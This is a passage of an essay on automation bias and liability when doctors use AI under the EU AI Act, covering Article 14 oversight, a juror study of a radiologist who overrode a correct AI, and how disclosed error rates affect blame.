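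An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that better systems make this worse, because people trust an accurate system more, and people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. The essay overstates its case against the Act when it claims that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, since the adopted text names automation bias. Trust also doesn't make everyone less watchful, as shown by the people with high complacency scores who detected more failures. But acknowledging automation bias does not prevent it, and in the trial in Pakistan even physicians with AI training did worse when given flawed advice.

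In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier find the awareness requirement hard to enforce and argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of automation bias: the system's design and the context in which people use it. A hospital controls much of that context. The provider of a sepsis program can warn doctors about automation bias, but it can't give them more time per patient or remove the paperwork needed to overrule an alert.

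Article 14 gives the overseer some protection. A hospital could not lawfully use a high-risk program whose advice doctors had no power to reject, and a provider could not sell one without explaining its known limits. But the power to reject advice is useful only to someone who can tell when the advice is wrong. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart sound experiment had that power, yet few noticed the AI getting worse. To catch this, they would have needed the true diagnoses or someone else to monitor the AI. The objection is strongest where a hospital provides neither and still holds the doctor responsible.

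### Jurors and the radiologist who overrode the AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor was to blame. In a March 2026 *Nature Health* study, Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who overrode a correct AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the hypothetical case, in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

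The 282 participants each read one of two versions, in which the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the second, he read it without the AI and then again with it. An earlier version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that about 75% of participants sided with the patient in the first version and 53% in the second.

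The study collected individual opinions about one written case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence before they decide. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news site, notes that the study cannot predict real outcomes and that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses something.

Even so, the result suggests that radiologists have an incentive to defer to the AI. In the earlier example of 10,000 brain scans, the AI flagged 900 that looked clear to the radiologist, and nine of those patients had a bleed. If she dismisses all 900 alarms, her 891 correct decisions will never reach a court, but any of the nine missed bleeds might. A jury that sees only the missed bleeds cannot tell how often she was right to overrule the AI. She can protect herself by ordering further tests for all 900 patients, but most of the cost then falls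 on patients and the hospital.

Hospitals also have an incentive to make radiologists read each scan twice. This takes more time and may reduce blame without reducing errors, since deciding first did not improve accuracy in the heart sound experiment.

Information about the AI's errors can also affect blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same team, in which half of the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed. The proportion fell to a third when the researchers told participants the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong.

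The choice of error rate could matter as much as the decision to disclose one. In the example with 10,000 scans, the AI gives the all-clear to 8,920 patients, of whom 10 have a bleed, so its false omission rate is about 1 in 900. But only 100 of the 10,000 patients have a bleed, so the same AI misses 1 bleed in 10. Jurors might react differently to those two figures, and Article 15 does not specify which one a provider must publish.
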